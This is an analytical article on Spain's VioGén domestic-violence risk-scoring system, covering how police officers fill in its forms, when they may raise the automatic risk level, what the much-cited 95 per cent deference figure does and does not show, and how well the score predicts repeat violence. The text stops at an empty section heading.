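# Police Deference to Algorithmic Risk Scores in Domestic Violence Cases

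## How a risk score is made and used in a Spanish police station

Spain's Interior Ministry has used a computer system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner, and to follow their cases afterwards. A police officer fills in a standard form about the man, the woman and the violence. A formula turns the answers into a risk level, which determines the protection the police must give the woman. Officers may raise the level, but they reportedly leave it unchanged in about 95 per cent of cases, and some men have later killed women whom the system had graded as low risk. This raises the questions of whether officers defer to the score too readily and who should be held responsible when a woman graded as low risk is killed. The answers depend on which decisions the procedure leaves to the officer.

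The legal basis is a 2004 law on gender violence, which Spanish law defines as violence by a man against a woman who is or was his partner. The Interior Ministry issued its first protocol for grading risk in July 2007 and has rewritten it several times since. The current protocol is the annex to Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order that binds the police forces using the system. It took effect on 30 June 2025 and governs a rebuilt platform, VioGén 2.

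On 30 November 2026 the police were following 106,553 active cases, according to the ministry data in Región Digital's *Extremadura registra 3.046 casos activos por violencia de género* (2026). Of these, 84 per cent were rated low risk and less than 1 per cent high or extreme. *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados* (Baena, 2026) gives totals since 2007 of 807,449 women assessed and 948,429 cases. There are more cases than women because each case links one woman to one man, so a woman who has reported two partners has two cases. The National Police, the Guardia Civil (the other national force), the regional police of Navarre and 862 local forces have access to VioGén. The regional police of Catalonia and the Basque Country manage their cases outside it.

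By January 2025, VioGén had 31,352 police users and held more than 7.1 million risk assessments, according to the Ministerio del Interior. The same preamble gives a figure of more than 831,500 women, but this appears to be a count of cases, because the ministry's statistical bulletin, *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025), listed only 768,453 victims in 878,034 cases nine months later. On that reading, there were between eight and nine assessments per case. Most of the scores that officers see are therefore routine updates on women the police already know, rather than first assessments on the night of a complaint. VioGén has also attracted interest abroad, and the ministry's website lists visits by parliamentary delegations from Britain, Germany and France.

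### From the complaint to the risk level

Suppose a woman walks into a Guardia Civil post and reports that her husband has hit her and threatened to kill her if she leaves him. The officer first searches VioGén for both names, since either may appear in an earlier case, and then opens a new case. The interview should take place somewhere private, with open questions and, if possible, no time limit. The police must assess the risk even if she decides not to file a complaint.

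The officer then completes the VPR, the form for a first assessment or a new incident. A second form, the VPER, is used for periodic reassessment. The Ministerio del Interior's protocol requires the officers on the case to fill in the VPR themselves, "never the victim", although it is often described, by Baena for example, as a 35-item questionnaire that the victim answers. The officers should check her account against other sources, such as the man, witnesses, relatives, documents and the colleagues who went to the scene. They answer each item with yes, no or "not known". The items include threats or plans to harm her, exaggerated jealousy, the man's history of violence or addiction, and whether she has said that she wants to end the relationship.

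Before any formula runs, an officer has to judge whether a remark was a threat, whether the jealousy was exaggerated, and whether to believe a husband who denies everything. The officers handling the initial investigation make these judgements, and specialised staff take over only at the first reassessment. According to the protocol, the accuracy of the tools depends closely on the quality of the data that officers enter, and the first assessment largely shapes what the police do later.

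Officers should complete the form only once they have sufficient, corroborated information, yet they must have a risk level in the system before the woman leaves the station. If the husband has not been located and no neighbour has been interviewed, they cannot fully meet both requirements. The protocol therefore lets officers redo the VPR as often as necessary until they send their report to the court, with a limit of 72 hours. The stated purpose is to reduce the number of items marked "not known". Only the last version, called the "consolidated" VPR, goes into the court file.

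Once the officer has finished the form, the system automatically assigns one of four levels: low, medium, high or extreme. The protocol prints neither the weights nor the cut-off points behind them. It does state that the system has no machine learning and that its cut-offs do not shift as it operates, so the same answers should produce the same level on any day in any station. (Whether EU law nonetheless treats such a system as artificial intelligence is a separate question.)

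The system generates a report of the consolidated result, with the items, the answers and the risk level. The report goes to the judge and the prosecutor, who will decide on a restraining order. The protocol's list of what the report contains does not include the level before an officer changed it or the officer's reasons for changing it.

### What the officer may change

At the end of each complete assessment, officers see the automatic risk level and may raise it if they judge this necessary to protect the woman better, based on signs that the form's risk indicators do not reflect. The protocol has no provision for lowering it. The same upward-only rule applies to later reassessments, where officers may also draw on professional observations and on information that other institutions have entered in the system.

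Under the rule, an officer may raise the level because of a sign that the indicators do not reflect, but not obviously because the officer disagrees about what the existing information means. Suppose the woman's sister phones to report that the husband has emptied the joint account and given away his dog, and no item on the form covers either fact. The officer may then raise the level. Another officer may have no new fact but, having seen many such cases, think the formula gives too little weight to the death threat already marked "yes" on the form. On a strict reading, this officer has no ground for an override, the term used here for a change to the level that the system assigned.

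Under another, much broader clause of the Ministerio del Interior protocol, the officer supervises the assessment and adopts the final decision on it, "whether in agreement or disagreement" with the system, based on the available information and the officer's own knowledge and experience. But the officer must do this under the protocol's rules, so an officer who thinks a level is too high can disagree with it but must still adopt it. Formally, then, every risk level in VioGén is an officer's decision, even when the officer left the system's level unchanged.

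The officer sees the automatic level before deciding whether to change it. The protocol does not require officers to record their own grade beforehand or to give a written reason for leaving the level as it stands, whereas raising it takes a deliberate act and a justification. The procedure therefore does not itself produce a record of what the officer thought before seeing the score. An officer who left the level unchanged may have agreed with it, had doubts but not acted on them, or never considered the matter.

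A reasonable argument for the one-way rule is that it prevents an officer from lowering the level when he underrates the danger because he finds the husband plausible or has met the couple before. The drawback is that a case rated too high keeps taking up patrol hours until the answers on a later form lower its level.

Officers' judgement can also affect the outcome in ways less visible than overrides. An officer who doubts the woman's account can mark "not known" on the form where a colleague would have marked "yes", and can redo the VPR before it becomes final. The upward-only rule does not apply to these answers. An officer can also add protection without changing the risk level, because the measures attached to each level are a minimum and the police may take any others they think useful. If a patrol car passes a low-risk woman's house every night for a week, the override figures still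 count the case as deference, although the police have hardly deferred to the score.

### The second scale, for lethal violence

The answers on the VPR also go into a second calculation, the H-scale (H for homicide). The ministry introduced it with the 2019 protocol, which came into force on 13 March of that year according to Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 5/2021* (2021). The main scale estimates the chance that the man will attack again in any way, while the H-scale identifies a specific combination of answers associated with very serious or lethal violence.

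When that combination appears, the system raises the risk level of a case that would otherwise have been rated low and marks the case as one of "special relevance", without any decision by the officer. The police report then automatically includes a warning to the judge and the prosecutor that the case is potentially lethal, with a recommendation for further expert assessment on the court's side. The 2025 protocol describes the warning at length but leaves out the arithmetic. The Ministerio del Interior's bulletin is consistent with this account, though, because it defines special relevance as occurring only at medium, high or extreme risk.

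When a case with the mark is rated medium or high risk, officers must also wait at least seven days after the VPR before the first reassessment. The protocol says this is to prevent a sudden drop in the risk level during the most dangerous period. At medium risk, they must also ask the prosecutor to seek an electronic tracking device for the man, a measure that otherwise begins at high risk.

Baena reports that 14,046 active cases carried the mark at the end of August 2026, nearly all of them at medium level. There were 17,533 active cases above low risk on that date, so four in five of the women with more than the minimum protection had the H-scale's warning on their files. The counts do not show how many of these cases the H-scale raised from low and how many would have reached medium on the main scale alone, but they do show that a second automated step accounts for a large part of the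 rises from low risk. Any count of how often the risk level changed has to separate these automatic rises from the ones that officers made.

A parallel warning covers children in the woman's care when the answers suggest that the man may also be violent towards them. Región Digital reported 1,692 such cases as of the end of November 2026.

### What each level brings

For each risk level, the police must immediately apply a set of protection measures, adapted to the circumstances of the case. Each set includes the measures for the levels below it.

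| Risk level | Active cases, 30 November 2026 | Main measures | Later reassessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,479 | Give her contact numbers, safety advice and referrals; keep in touch in person or by telephone; ask the man to hand over any licensed weapons voluntarily | Within 60 days with court measures in force, 90 without |
| Medium | 16,115 | Interview her in person; watch her home, workplace and children's school occasionally and at random; accompany her to court or public offices if there may be danger; check that he obeys court orders | Within 30 days |
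| High | 937 | Watch his movements often and at random; interview him occasionally; ask the prosecutor to seek a tracking device; discuss moving her if the police have not found him | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | 22 | Guard her permanently and in person; watch the school at entry and leaving times; control his movements intensively | Within 72 hours |

Police protection changes most in practice between low and medium risk. At low risk, the Ministerio del Interior describes the basic help as the same guidance and information that any other citizen would get, and later contact may be by telephone if the unit lacks the means for a visit. From medium upwards, officers spend some time near the woman's home and workplace. If the system grades the woman in the example as low, she goes home with a list of phone numbers and advice about her passwords, and her husband is asked to hand in his shotgun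 if he owns one. At medium, a patrol also passes at irregular hours. For most women, an officer's decision whether to override the score has its largest effect at this boundary, and 84 per cent of active cases lie below it.

Raising a case's risk level also commits other people's time. When the required measures exceed what the officers on the case can decide or carry out, they must refer it to someone who can assign the staff, and record the referral. An officer in a small post who raises a case from medium to high is asking a superior for surveillance hours every week. The protocol does not list this demand on staff as a factor in setting the level, and it should not be one, but it is part of the situation in which officers decide.

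### Reassessment, and how a case closes

For cases at medium risk or above, the police complete the first VPER after the first court decision on a restraining order, and no later than 15 days after the VPR. The same applies to a low-risk case once a court has imposed protective measures. The intervals in the table start after this first VPER. At this first reassessment, the specialised officers also tell the woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, in a form that leaves a record, and agree a personal safety plan with her. If the man attacks again or breaches a court order, the police start again with a new VPR.

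Officers cannot lower a risk level manually, so it falls only when the answers on a new form produce a lower one. The police notify the judge and the prosecutor of a reassessment only when the level has risen, so a judge who saw "high" in March may not know that the same woman was "low" by June.

Officers can reduce protection in one way, by making a case inactive. They may do so at low risk when no criminal court measures are in force and when, in the evaluator's judgement, the objective conditions for another assault are clearly absent. They must have been in contact with the woman at least once, preferably face to face, and must have reassessed the risk after the court declined to order protection. A case that was at medium or above in the previous three months, or of special relevance in the previous year, must first go through at least three months of supervision. Officers may not lower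 a woman's risk level from medium to low themselves, but once the formula has done so, they may decide to stop following her case. In October 2025 the Ministerio del Interior counted 766,973 inactive cases, about seven for every active one. Some became inactive for other reasons, such as when the man was in prison or the woman repeatedly refused protection.

### What changed with VioGén 2

Before 2025 there were five levels. The lowest was "not appreciated", meaning that the form had detected no particular risk, and the Ministerio de Igualdad, Spain's equality ministry, still lists it in its description of the older system. The new protocol removes this level because, the Ministerio del Interior explains, some of the men in those cases attacked again, and the attacks could be serious. "Not appreciated" was supposed to mean the same risk as in the general population, while "low" now means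 roughly the average risk among women who have reported a partner, which is higher.

The low risk level is now divided in two, depending on whether court measures against the man are in force. Police reassess cases in one group within 60 days and cases in the other within 90. Baena notes that the list of indicators also keeps changing.

Because of the merger, comparing figures from before and after 2025 can be misleading. Women whom the old system would have placed at "not appreciated" now count as low, so the low group is larger and more mixed. The rates of new attacks among "low" cases in 2018 and 2026 therefore describe different groups of women. Override figures are also hard to compare, because a change from "not appreciated" to "low" used to count as an override and that step no longer exists.

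### Terms for judging reliance on a score

Whether an officer is wrong to rely on a risk level depends partly on the kind of tool. In an actuarial tool, the formula's result is final. A case scored "medium" stays medium even if the officer can see the husband waiting across the street. A semi-actuarial tool computes the level in the same way but lets a professional adjust it, so the same officer could raise the case to "high". The protocol classes both the VPR and the VPER as semi-actuarial, which is accurate only for raising a level. Officers cannot lower one, so for an officer who thinks the level is too high, VioGén works as an actuarial tool under the protocol's own definition.

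In structured professional judgement, by contrast, the assessor uses a checklist as a guide and then sets the grade without a formula. Most police forces in England and Wales use such a checklist, called DASH. An officer may tick only a few items and still grade the case as high risk because one of them was strangulation. The officer has no computed grade to defer to, but can still rely on the number of ticks.

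Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite having information that should lead one to depart from it. Justified reliance means following a tool because it is more likely than one's own judgement to be right in the case at hand. Two officers might each accept a risk level of "low" for different reasons. The first has heard from the woman's sister that the husband has been sleeping in his car outside her flat, but finds no item on the form that fits and accepts the level because the computer produced it, which is automation bias. The second has no information beyond the form and knows that hunches about couples are often wrong. This officer is right to accept the level if the formula does better than such hunches, which is an empirical question. The two cases look identical in the system's records, so a high rate of unchanged levels could reflect either automation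 bias or justified reliance. This causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence on VioGén.

A false negative is a case graded as low risk in which the woman is attacked again. There are several ways to express how often this happens, and they are easily confused. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 women are attacked again within a year. The tool had graded 300 of the 1,000 as medium risk or above, including 60 of the 100 who were attacked again. Its *sensitivity* is the share of the women attacked again whom it had graded medium or above, which is 60 per cent. The other 40 women are the false negatives. Its *specificity* is the share of the women not attacked again whom it had graded low, which is 660 out of 900, or 73 per cent. *Predictive value* is the share of cases with a given grade in which the prediction proved right. It is 20 per cent for "medium or above" (60 out of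 300) and 94 per cent for "low" (660 out of 700).

An officer at the desk sees only a grade and does not know who will be attacked, so predictive value is the measure closest to what the officer needs. It also depends heavily on how common the event is, and killings are very rare compared with assaults. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 women out of 100,000 are killed, and that a tool flags 16,000 women, including 40 of those 50. Its sensitivity would be an impressive 80 per cent, but only one flagged woman in 400 is killed, so nearly every warning will look like a false alarm to the officers who act on it. A ministry could truthfully report that its low grade was right 99.99 per cent of the time, even though ten of the 84,000 women graded low were killed.

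## Usage records: how often officers change the score

The usual evidence that Spanish officers defer to VioGén is a single figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis, which reported that they kept the automatic risk level in about 95 per cent of cases. The figure predates every form the police have used since 2016. It also counts only disagreements that officers entered in the system, and an officer can disagree with a score in several ways that leave no entry.

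### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Most accounts give the figure second-hand. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), published by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, attributes it to "a 2014 study" that it doesn't name. The New York Times has attributed it to officials. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, at one point introduces it with "our data shows", but Eticas never obtained the ministry's data and cites a thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona for the figure.

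The law article *La diligencia policial de valoración del riesgo de violencia de género* (Sánchez López, 2019) gives the full reference for the thesis. The thesis is *Violencia contra la mujer. Marco histórico evolutivo y predicción del nivel de riesgo*, from the department of biological and health psychology at the Autonomous University of Madrid.

The Interior Ministry relies on the same thesis. In *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book the ministry published about its own system, González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas (2018) cite Zurita Bayona and write that officers' agreement with the automatic result is usually very high, on the order of 95 per cent. VioGén asks officers whether they agree at the end of each assessment, after summarising the answers. An officer who disagrees picks another level and gives reasons.

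The figure is therefore a rounded share of "yes" answers to an on-screen question. Zurita Bayona also contributed to the ministry's book. That is no reason to think the figure is wrong, since only someone close to the system was likely to have the records. Eticas complains that most research on VioGén comes from people who developed it or have ties to the ministry, but Eticas's own main evidence of deference comes from much the same group.

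None of these three works reports how many assessments Zurita Bayona counted, over which years, or whether they were first assessments or reassessments. None gives a later count. Applying the 95 per cent figure to VioGén 2 means extrapolating from a much older system.

Eticas also reports the figure inconsistently. In one passage it writes that officers keep the level in 95 per cent of cases, but in another it writes that "95% of police officers chose to not alter" the score, which is a claim about officers rather than cases. If officers override 5 per cent of assessments, nearly every officer could be overriding now and then, or a few could be doing so constantly while the rest never do. A ministry that wanted to improve matters would introduce new rules for everyone in the first situation and look at particular stations in the second.

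Elsewhere Eticas states that officers "only increase the risk" in 5 per cent of cases. That may be right, but the ministry's 2018 book says that the officer may assign whichever level seems most appropriate, and does not say that changes could only be increases. If officers could still lower levels when Zurita Bayona counted the changes, some of the 5 per cent were reductions, and officers raised the level less often than Eticas supposes. If officers could only raise levels, the figure does not count those who thought the level too high.

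### What officers were agreeing with

The form has changed substantially since 2014. According to González Álvarez and colleagues, the first VPR had 20 items in 2007, and the ministry revised it five times by 2010, when it reached version 3.1. Officers used that version until 2016, so the figure must describe version 3.1 or an earlier one. Version 4.0, with 39 indicators, replaced it in September 2016. A version with 35 indicators and the H-scale for lethal violence followed in 2019, and VioGén 2 followed in 2025. Officers' willingness to accept the 2014 formula is weak evidence of whether they would accept the current one, which has different items, different weights and one fewer risk level.

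The risk levels police assigned have also changed. Eticas reprints official figures for active cases from around the end of each year. In 2015, 68 per cent of cases were rated "not appreciated" and 26 per cent low, leaving about 6 per cent at medium or above. By 2021, "not appreciated" had fallen to 45 per cent, low had risen to 42 per cent, and almost 13 per cent were at medium or above. Eticas calls this distribution stable, which seems inconsistent with its own table. Around the time of the thesis, then, officers who agreed with the system were mostly agreeing that a woman needed little or no special protection.

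A lopsided distribution also pushes agreement up for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose two people graded the 2015 cases at random, each using the levels in the proportions just given. They would agree whenever both happened to say "not appreciated", both "low", and so on:

0.68² + 0.26² + 0.06² ≈ 0.53

Officers and the formula would agree more than half the time by chance. With the proportions of November 2026, when 84 per cent of active cases were low and 15 per cent medium, the same calculation gives 73 per cent. The actual rate of 95 per cent is well above both figures, so chance alone does not explain the agreement. But a 95 per cent rate under VioGén 2 would be less impressive, or less alarming, than the same rate in 2014, because chance now accounts for more of it.

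The H-scale also complicates the comparison because it now raises some cases automatically. In 2014, an officer alarmed by a man's suicide threats might have raised the risk level by hand. Today the same officer may find the case already at medium and see no need to change it. The override rate would then fall even though the officer was no more deferential than before. The effect could be sizeable, since López Ossorio, the psychologist who has long run VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that high-risk cases almost doubled with the 2019 form.

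### Cases, assessments and women

The 95 per cent also depends on which assessments are counted. VioGén now holds between eight and nine assessments per case, and most are periodic updates. In a sample of cases from late 2016 described in the ministry's book, 82.5 per cent of reassessments involved no new incident. An officer who phones a woman after two months and learns of nothing new has little reason to change the score.

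The pooled override rate can conceal a very different rate at the first assessment, when the officer has just met the woman and knows things that no item covers. Suppose officers complete 1,000 assessments, of which 120 are first assessments and 880 are later ones. They raise the system's risk level in 30 of the first assessments and 20 of the later ones. The system's level stands in 95 per cent of all assessments, but officers override it in a quarter of first assessments.

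The share of women affected also differs from the share of assessments overridden, because a case can have several assessments. If officers overrode 5 per cent of assessments at random, and each case had eight assessments, about a third of cases would have at least one override (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). Overrides probably cluster in the same worrying cases, so the true share would be lower. A breakdown by type of form and starting level would settle most of these questions, and the ministry could presumably produce one from its existing records.

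### What an override rate can show

Suppose now that all 1,000 assessments are of the same kind, and that officers raise the level in 50 of them. To know whether they deferred, we would need to know what they would have decided without seeing the score. The table gives three hypothetical scenarios, each assuming that officers would have graded those 50 cases higher even without the score.

| Without the score, officers would have graded | Levels raised | Disagreements with no entry in the system |
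|---|---|---|
| 200 cases higher, none lower | 50 | 150 |
| 50 cases higher, none lower | 50 | 0 |
| 50 cases higher, 100 lower | 50 | 100 |

All three rows produce the same statistic, though officers behaved differently in each. In the top row, they dropped three quarters of their disagreements once they saw the screen. In the middle row, they dropped none and agreed with the formula 95 per cent of the time. In the bottom row, they acted on every disagreement that the upward-only rule allowed, and the rule blocked the other 100.

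Under VioGén 2, the rule can hide an officer's view that the level is too high only in cases rated medium or above, because low is the lowest level. Those made up 16 per cent of active cases in November 2026. Before 2025, an officer might also have thought that a "low" case belonged in "not appreciated", so the rule could have hidden more disagreement of this kind.

The assumption about the 50 overrides also favours the officers, because some people notice a danger only when the score looks wrong. An officer who would have written "low" unprompted may see "low" on the screen, think of the woman's face and raise it. If 20 of the 50 overrides arose this way, officers in the top row dropped 170 of their 200 disagreements, rather than 150. The net figure combines the disagreements that the score suppressed with those it prompted.

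Eticas concludes more firmly that officers clearly treat the score as more than a recommendation and are delegating their agency to the system, since they so rarely change the level. It describes VioGén as in practice an automated system with "minimal and inconsistent human oversight". The top row of the table would support that reading, but the 95 per cent figure is also consistent with the middle row, which would not. Even in the top row, whether dropping those 150 disagreements did any harm depends on whether the officers or the formula would have been right about them.

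*El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) gives a reason to expect suppression. An official who contradicts an algorithm has to justify the decision alone and will be blamed if it turns out badly, while one who follows it can blame the protocol. This is plausible in general, but it fits VioGén less well. One of the article's examples is an official who lowers a violent man's alert level before he attacks again, which VioGén's current rule forbids. Nobody is likely to blame an officer for giving a woman too much protection, so if fear of blame were the main influence, officers would probably raise levels freely, and they apparently do not.

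The extra work of raising a level may explain more. An officer can accept the score with a click, but has to give written reasons to override it and, at the higher levels, request other people's working hours. Eticas suggests that officers override less when they are overworked, citing a 2020 article by Estévez Mendoza on the pandemic months. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Eticas presents the effect in its introduction as something "some suggest", but in its findings as a fact, without giving override rates from before and during the pandemic.

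### Overrides that leave no trace

An officer who wants a different level can also get one by answering the form differently. Version 4.0 of the VPR used yes-or-no items to make the answers more objective, and González Álvarez and colleagues say the automatic formula is meant to reduce the subjectivity of tens of thousands of assessors. But the answers still depend on the officer's judgement, and some items leave a lot of room for it.

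The *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), a manual for officers completing the form, lists one indicator for disrespect towards authority or its agents in the past year, and another for threats or contempt towards third parties. If a man swore at a traffic warden, one officer might count it as disrespect for authority because it fits a pattern, while another might not because swearing at traffic wardens is common. Both judgements are defensible, and either officer may be swayed by a general sense of how dangerous the man is.

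A single answer matters more when the score is close to a cut-off. In version 4.0, whose scale and cut-offs Eticas reprints from López Ossorio's 2017 thesis, the 39 indicators totalled about 77 points, an average of about two each, and medium risk began just above 21.9. A woman with 21 points was rated low risk. One more "yes" of average weight raised her score to 23 and her rating to medium, which brought patrols past her home.

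The reassessment form of the same generation, the VPER 4.0, was even more sensitive. It subtracted points for protective circumstances, so its scale ran below zero. "Low" covered only the narrow band from −3.09 to −2.19, less than one point wide. The form had 34 risk indicators worth 73 points between them, again about two points each. A woman at −3.5 was at "not appreciated", and one additional risk answer of average weight would have carried her straight over "low" and into "medium". Protective answers moved cases the other way just as easily. (The weights varied and some were close to zero, so not every answer had this effect.)

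When a single answer can change the risk level, an officer hardly needs the override button. Changing a doubtful "no" to "yes" raises the level without requiring written reasons. Changing a "yes" to "no" can lower it, even though officers are only supposed to adjust the level upward. Either change may be honest, since a careful officer who sees a surprising result might recheck the form and decide that an answer was too harsh. The statistics would still count this as full agreement with the system, because the officer would then accept the second result.

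Officers can now do this openly by filling in the VPR again before it becomes final. One officer might mark the item on weapons "not known" at midnight, then change it to "yes" after finding the man's shotgun the next morning. Another might change the item on exaggerated jealousy after a night's sleep, without any new evidence. A judge sees only the final version, so cannot tell the two cases apart.

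The ministry's book contains a hint that officers did shape results in some such way. Its researchers followed a new sample of 7,147 complaints registered in October and November 2016 to see whether the forms still performed as they had in development. For the VPER, the distribution of cases across risk levels had shifted somewhat. González Álvarez and colleagues were not surprised, and attributed the shift largely to the kind of professional who carries out reassessments, and who was using the system efficiently according to "their best judgement and experience". The passage is vague and could refer to overrides, to answers on the form, or to both. But the system's developers evidently did not think that specialised officers were passively copying the computer's results.

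No one knows how common hidden overrides are. They could make the 95 per cent figure misleading, because some officers who appear to have deferred to the score had steered it, and some scores that appear to come from a neutral formula reflect an officer's prior opinion of the couple.

### Override rules elsewhere

The Basque police, the Ertzaintza, use a separate tool called EPV-R. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, it has 20 questions worth up to 48 points. More than 10 points means medium risk, more than 18 high and more than 24 severe. Officers must answer at least 12 questions, including six of the most predictive.

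As in VioGén, officers using EPV-R may raise the grade but never lower it, yet the reported practice is the opposite of VioGén's. Oskar Fernandez, the chief inspector who developed the police platform that holds the assessments, said: "We normally increase the grading on the risk offered by EPV-R." Asked how often, he replied that the force does not actively register it. The evidence for EPV-R is therefore one senior officer's impression, while the rate available for VioGén is old and comes without a description of the sample. If Fernandez is right, a rule that only allows increases does not by itself lead officers to leave the score unchanged.

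How often officers override a tool depends on how often it seems wrong to them, so comparing override rates between two police forces reveals little about deference unless the comparison accounts for the quality of their tools. A preliminary study from 2022, described by AlgorithmWatch, found that the Basque tool, EPV-R, classed 53 per cent of severe cases as non-severe when the dividing line was 10 points. Officers using a tool that misses half the severe cases ought to raise its grades more often than officers using a more accurate one. A higher override rate among Basque officers would therefore be weak evidence that they are more independent than their colleagues elsewhere in Spain.

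EPV-R also leaves plenty of room for hidden overrides. Officers use their own judgment to score a man's jealousy from 0 to 3. Fernandez defended this by arguing that jealousy is sometimes so obvious that nobody needs a psychologist to see it. A case with 8 points from the other items is rated low risk if the officer scores jealousy as 0 and medium risk if the officer scores it as 3. Another item is whether the man or the woman is foreign, which the police take to mean from a non-Western culture. There seems to be no list of countries, so officers decide that as well. This item is worth only one point, but that is enough to change the risk level of a case at the boundary.

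Canada's Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA) has an official override rate of zero by design, because its developers presented it as an actuarial tool. The rate therefore doesn't show whether the officers who fill it in agree with the scores.

Outside policing, Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Martínez Cristóbal discusses it together with VioGén as an example of professionals setting aside their own judgement. The article cites a 2024 audit of RisCanvi, the *Informe Tiresias*, on predictive performance, bias against particular groups, and high rates of false positives and false negatives. These findings are reasons to worry about anyone who relies on RisCanvi, but they do not show how much staff rely on it. Answering that would require data on how often staff depart from its result, and whether they do so more often when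 it is wrong.

### What the police would have to record

Eticas proposes that officers attach written reasons to every score, whether they raise it or leave it unchanged. This would help judges, who now receive a risk level with little explanation, and it would make agreeing with the score take slightly more effort. But it is a weaker test of deference than it seems, because officers would write their reasons after seeing the score, and people are good at justifying a number they have already seen. Under time pressure, many officers would probably paste in the same sentence every time.

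A better test is to ask officers for their own grade before the system displays its level. Comparing the two would show how often officers disagreed and in which direction, and the final level would show what they did about it. In the invented example, this would separate the officers who dropped 150 disagreements from those who had none to drop. It would also record when officers thought the level was too high, without allowing them to lower it.

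The ministry could ask officers for their own grade before they see the formula's in a random sample of 400 assessments, rather than for every woman in Spain. If officers would have graded a fifth of cases higher than the formula, about 80 such cases should appear in the sample, compared with about 20 if they would have graded a twentieth higher. Chance variation would very rarely make these two rates hard to distinguish. Studying the rarer high and extreme cases, or comparing one police force with another, would require a larger sample.

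Prior grades could later be used against the officer. Someone who wrote "high", accepted "low" and then learned of the woman's death would have left damaging evidence in the file. Officers who foresaw this might write "low" as a precaution, or raise the score in every doubtful case to match their own grade, and either habit would distort the measurement. Researchers could keep the sample anonymous, or have a second officer who is not involved in the case grade the same file without seeing the score. The second approach is cleaner, although someone reading a file misses whatever the first officer noticed in the room.

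Prior grades would still not capture changes to the answers. To track these, the system would have to save every version of the VPR with its time, its automatic level and a note of any new information that prompted a change. An analyst could then count how often the level changed between the first and last versions, and how often it changed without new evidence. The record should also show the level before and after the H-scale.

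González Álvarez and colleagues wrote in 2018 that officers who disagreed with the score had to give their reasons, and that these reasons were used to improve the system. If the ministry kept them, it has years of officers' explanations of what the formula missed. A published count of changes by year, form, starting level and reason would replace a rounded figure from 2014, though it would not show how many officers had doubts they did not record.

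## Follow-up studies: is the score right more often than the officer?

To find out whether the score or the officer was right, researchers have to follow women after the police have graded their risk and count how many report new violence. Even a complete record of officers' disagreements with VioGén would not show this. Researchers have done such follow-ups in Spain for VioGén's score and in England for grades that officers set themselves. The score predicts new violence moderately well for a few months, while the English officers, working from a checklist, did hardly better than chance. An officer should still override the score when they have the right extra information.

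### The 407 women in Madrid

*Eficacia predictiva de la valoración policial del riesgo* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and Andrés-Pueyo, 2016) is a follow-up study of 407 women who had reported a partner or former partner to the National Police in Madrid between November 2013 and January 2014. Officers had graded the women's risk with version 3.1 of the VPR, the form in use when the 95 per cent figure appeared. The researchers searched police records for new complaints against the same man, read each one, and discarded those that concerned only matters such as late maintenance payments. They excluded men in prison.

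The women's levels were "not appreciated" in 211 cases, low in 157, medium in 38 and high in one. For their main analysis, the researchers treated every level above "not appreciated" as a prediction of new violence. After three months the results were:

| Level on the form | New violence reported | None reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 17 | 179 | 196 |
| Not appreciated | 3 | 208 | 211 |
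| Total | 20 | 387 | 407 |

Sensitivity was 85 per cent (17 of 20) and specificity 54 per cent (208 of 387). Of the women flagged as at some risk, 8.7 per cent reported new violence, compared with 1.4 per cent of those rated "not appreciated". Among the flagged women, the rate rose from 7.6 per cent at low risk to 13 per cent at medium.

A common overall measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen woman who was attacked again had a higher grade than a randomly chosen woman who was not, counting ties as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The form scored 0.71, which is respectable for this kind of prediction, but with only 20 repeat cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.82.

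The form was less accurate over six months. In that time, 49 women reported new violence, and the form had flagged only 61 per cent of them. The other 19 were among the 211 women graded "not appreciated", or 9 per cent of that group. The AUC fell to 0.58, which López-Ossorio and colleagues describe as practically chance. They conclude that the police need to reassess each case within three months, the longest interval the rules then allowed.

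The officers also had little information. In 222 of the 407 cases they used only the woman's account, and in one case they used all four permitted types of source (the woman, the man, witnesses and technical reports). A better-informed officer could probably have improved on many of these grades.

### When an override helps

An officer who distrusted the form and raised the grade of all 211 women rated "not appreciated" would have been right three times and wrong 208 times, judged by the next three months. General distrust of the formula is therefore a poor reason to override it. The officer needs a sign that helps distinguish the three women from the other 208.

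Imagine a sign that is ten times as common among women who will be attacked again as among women who will not. It might be that the man has been sleeping in his car outside her flat. Say it is present for two of the three women and for 14 of the 208. An officer who raises every case with this sign raises 16 cases and is right about two of them, or one in eight. The same result follows from multiplying the odds of new violence by ten:

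odds before the sign: 3 / 208 ≈ 0.0144

odds after the sign: 0.0144 × 10 ≈ 0.144

risk after the sign: 0.144 / 1.144 ≈ 12.6 per cent

Her risk has risen from 1.4 to 12.6 per cent, above the 8.7 per cent among the women the form flagged. If their risk was high enough to justify more protection, so is hers. A sign that was only three times as common would raise her risk to about 4 per cent. The sign has to be about 6.6 times as common to bring her risk level with the flagged group's.

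The sign also has to be something the form does not already record. If an officer raises the risk level because of an answer the formula has already used, that answer counts twice. This is a reasonable argument for VioGén's rule that officers should base an override on signs the indicators do not reflect.

An officer's extra knowledge is worth most when the form is old, because a weaker sign is then enough to raise an unflagged woman's risk to that of the flagged women. At six months the risk was 9 per cent among women graded "not appreciated" and 15 per cent among flagged women. A sign less than twice as common among women who face further violence as among those who don't would close that gap, and one ten times as common would raise the risk to about 50 per cent.

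In practice, an officer has to guess how often men who sleep in their cars go on to attack and how often they give up and go home. Experience improves that guess only if the officer later learns what happened to the women.

### Later versions of the form

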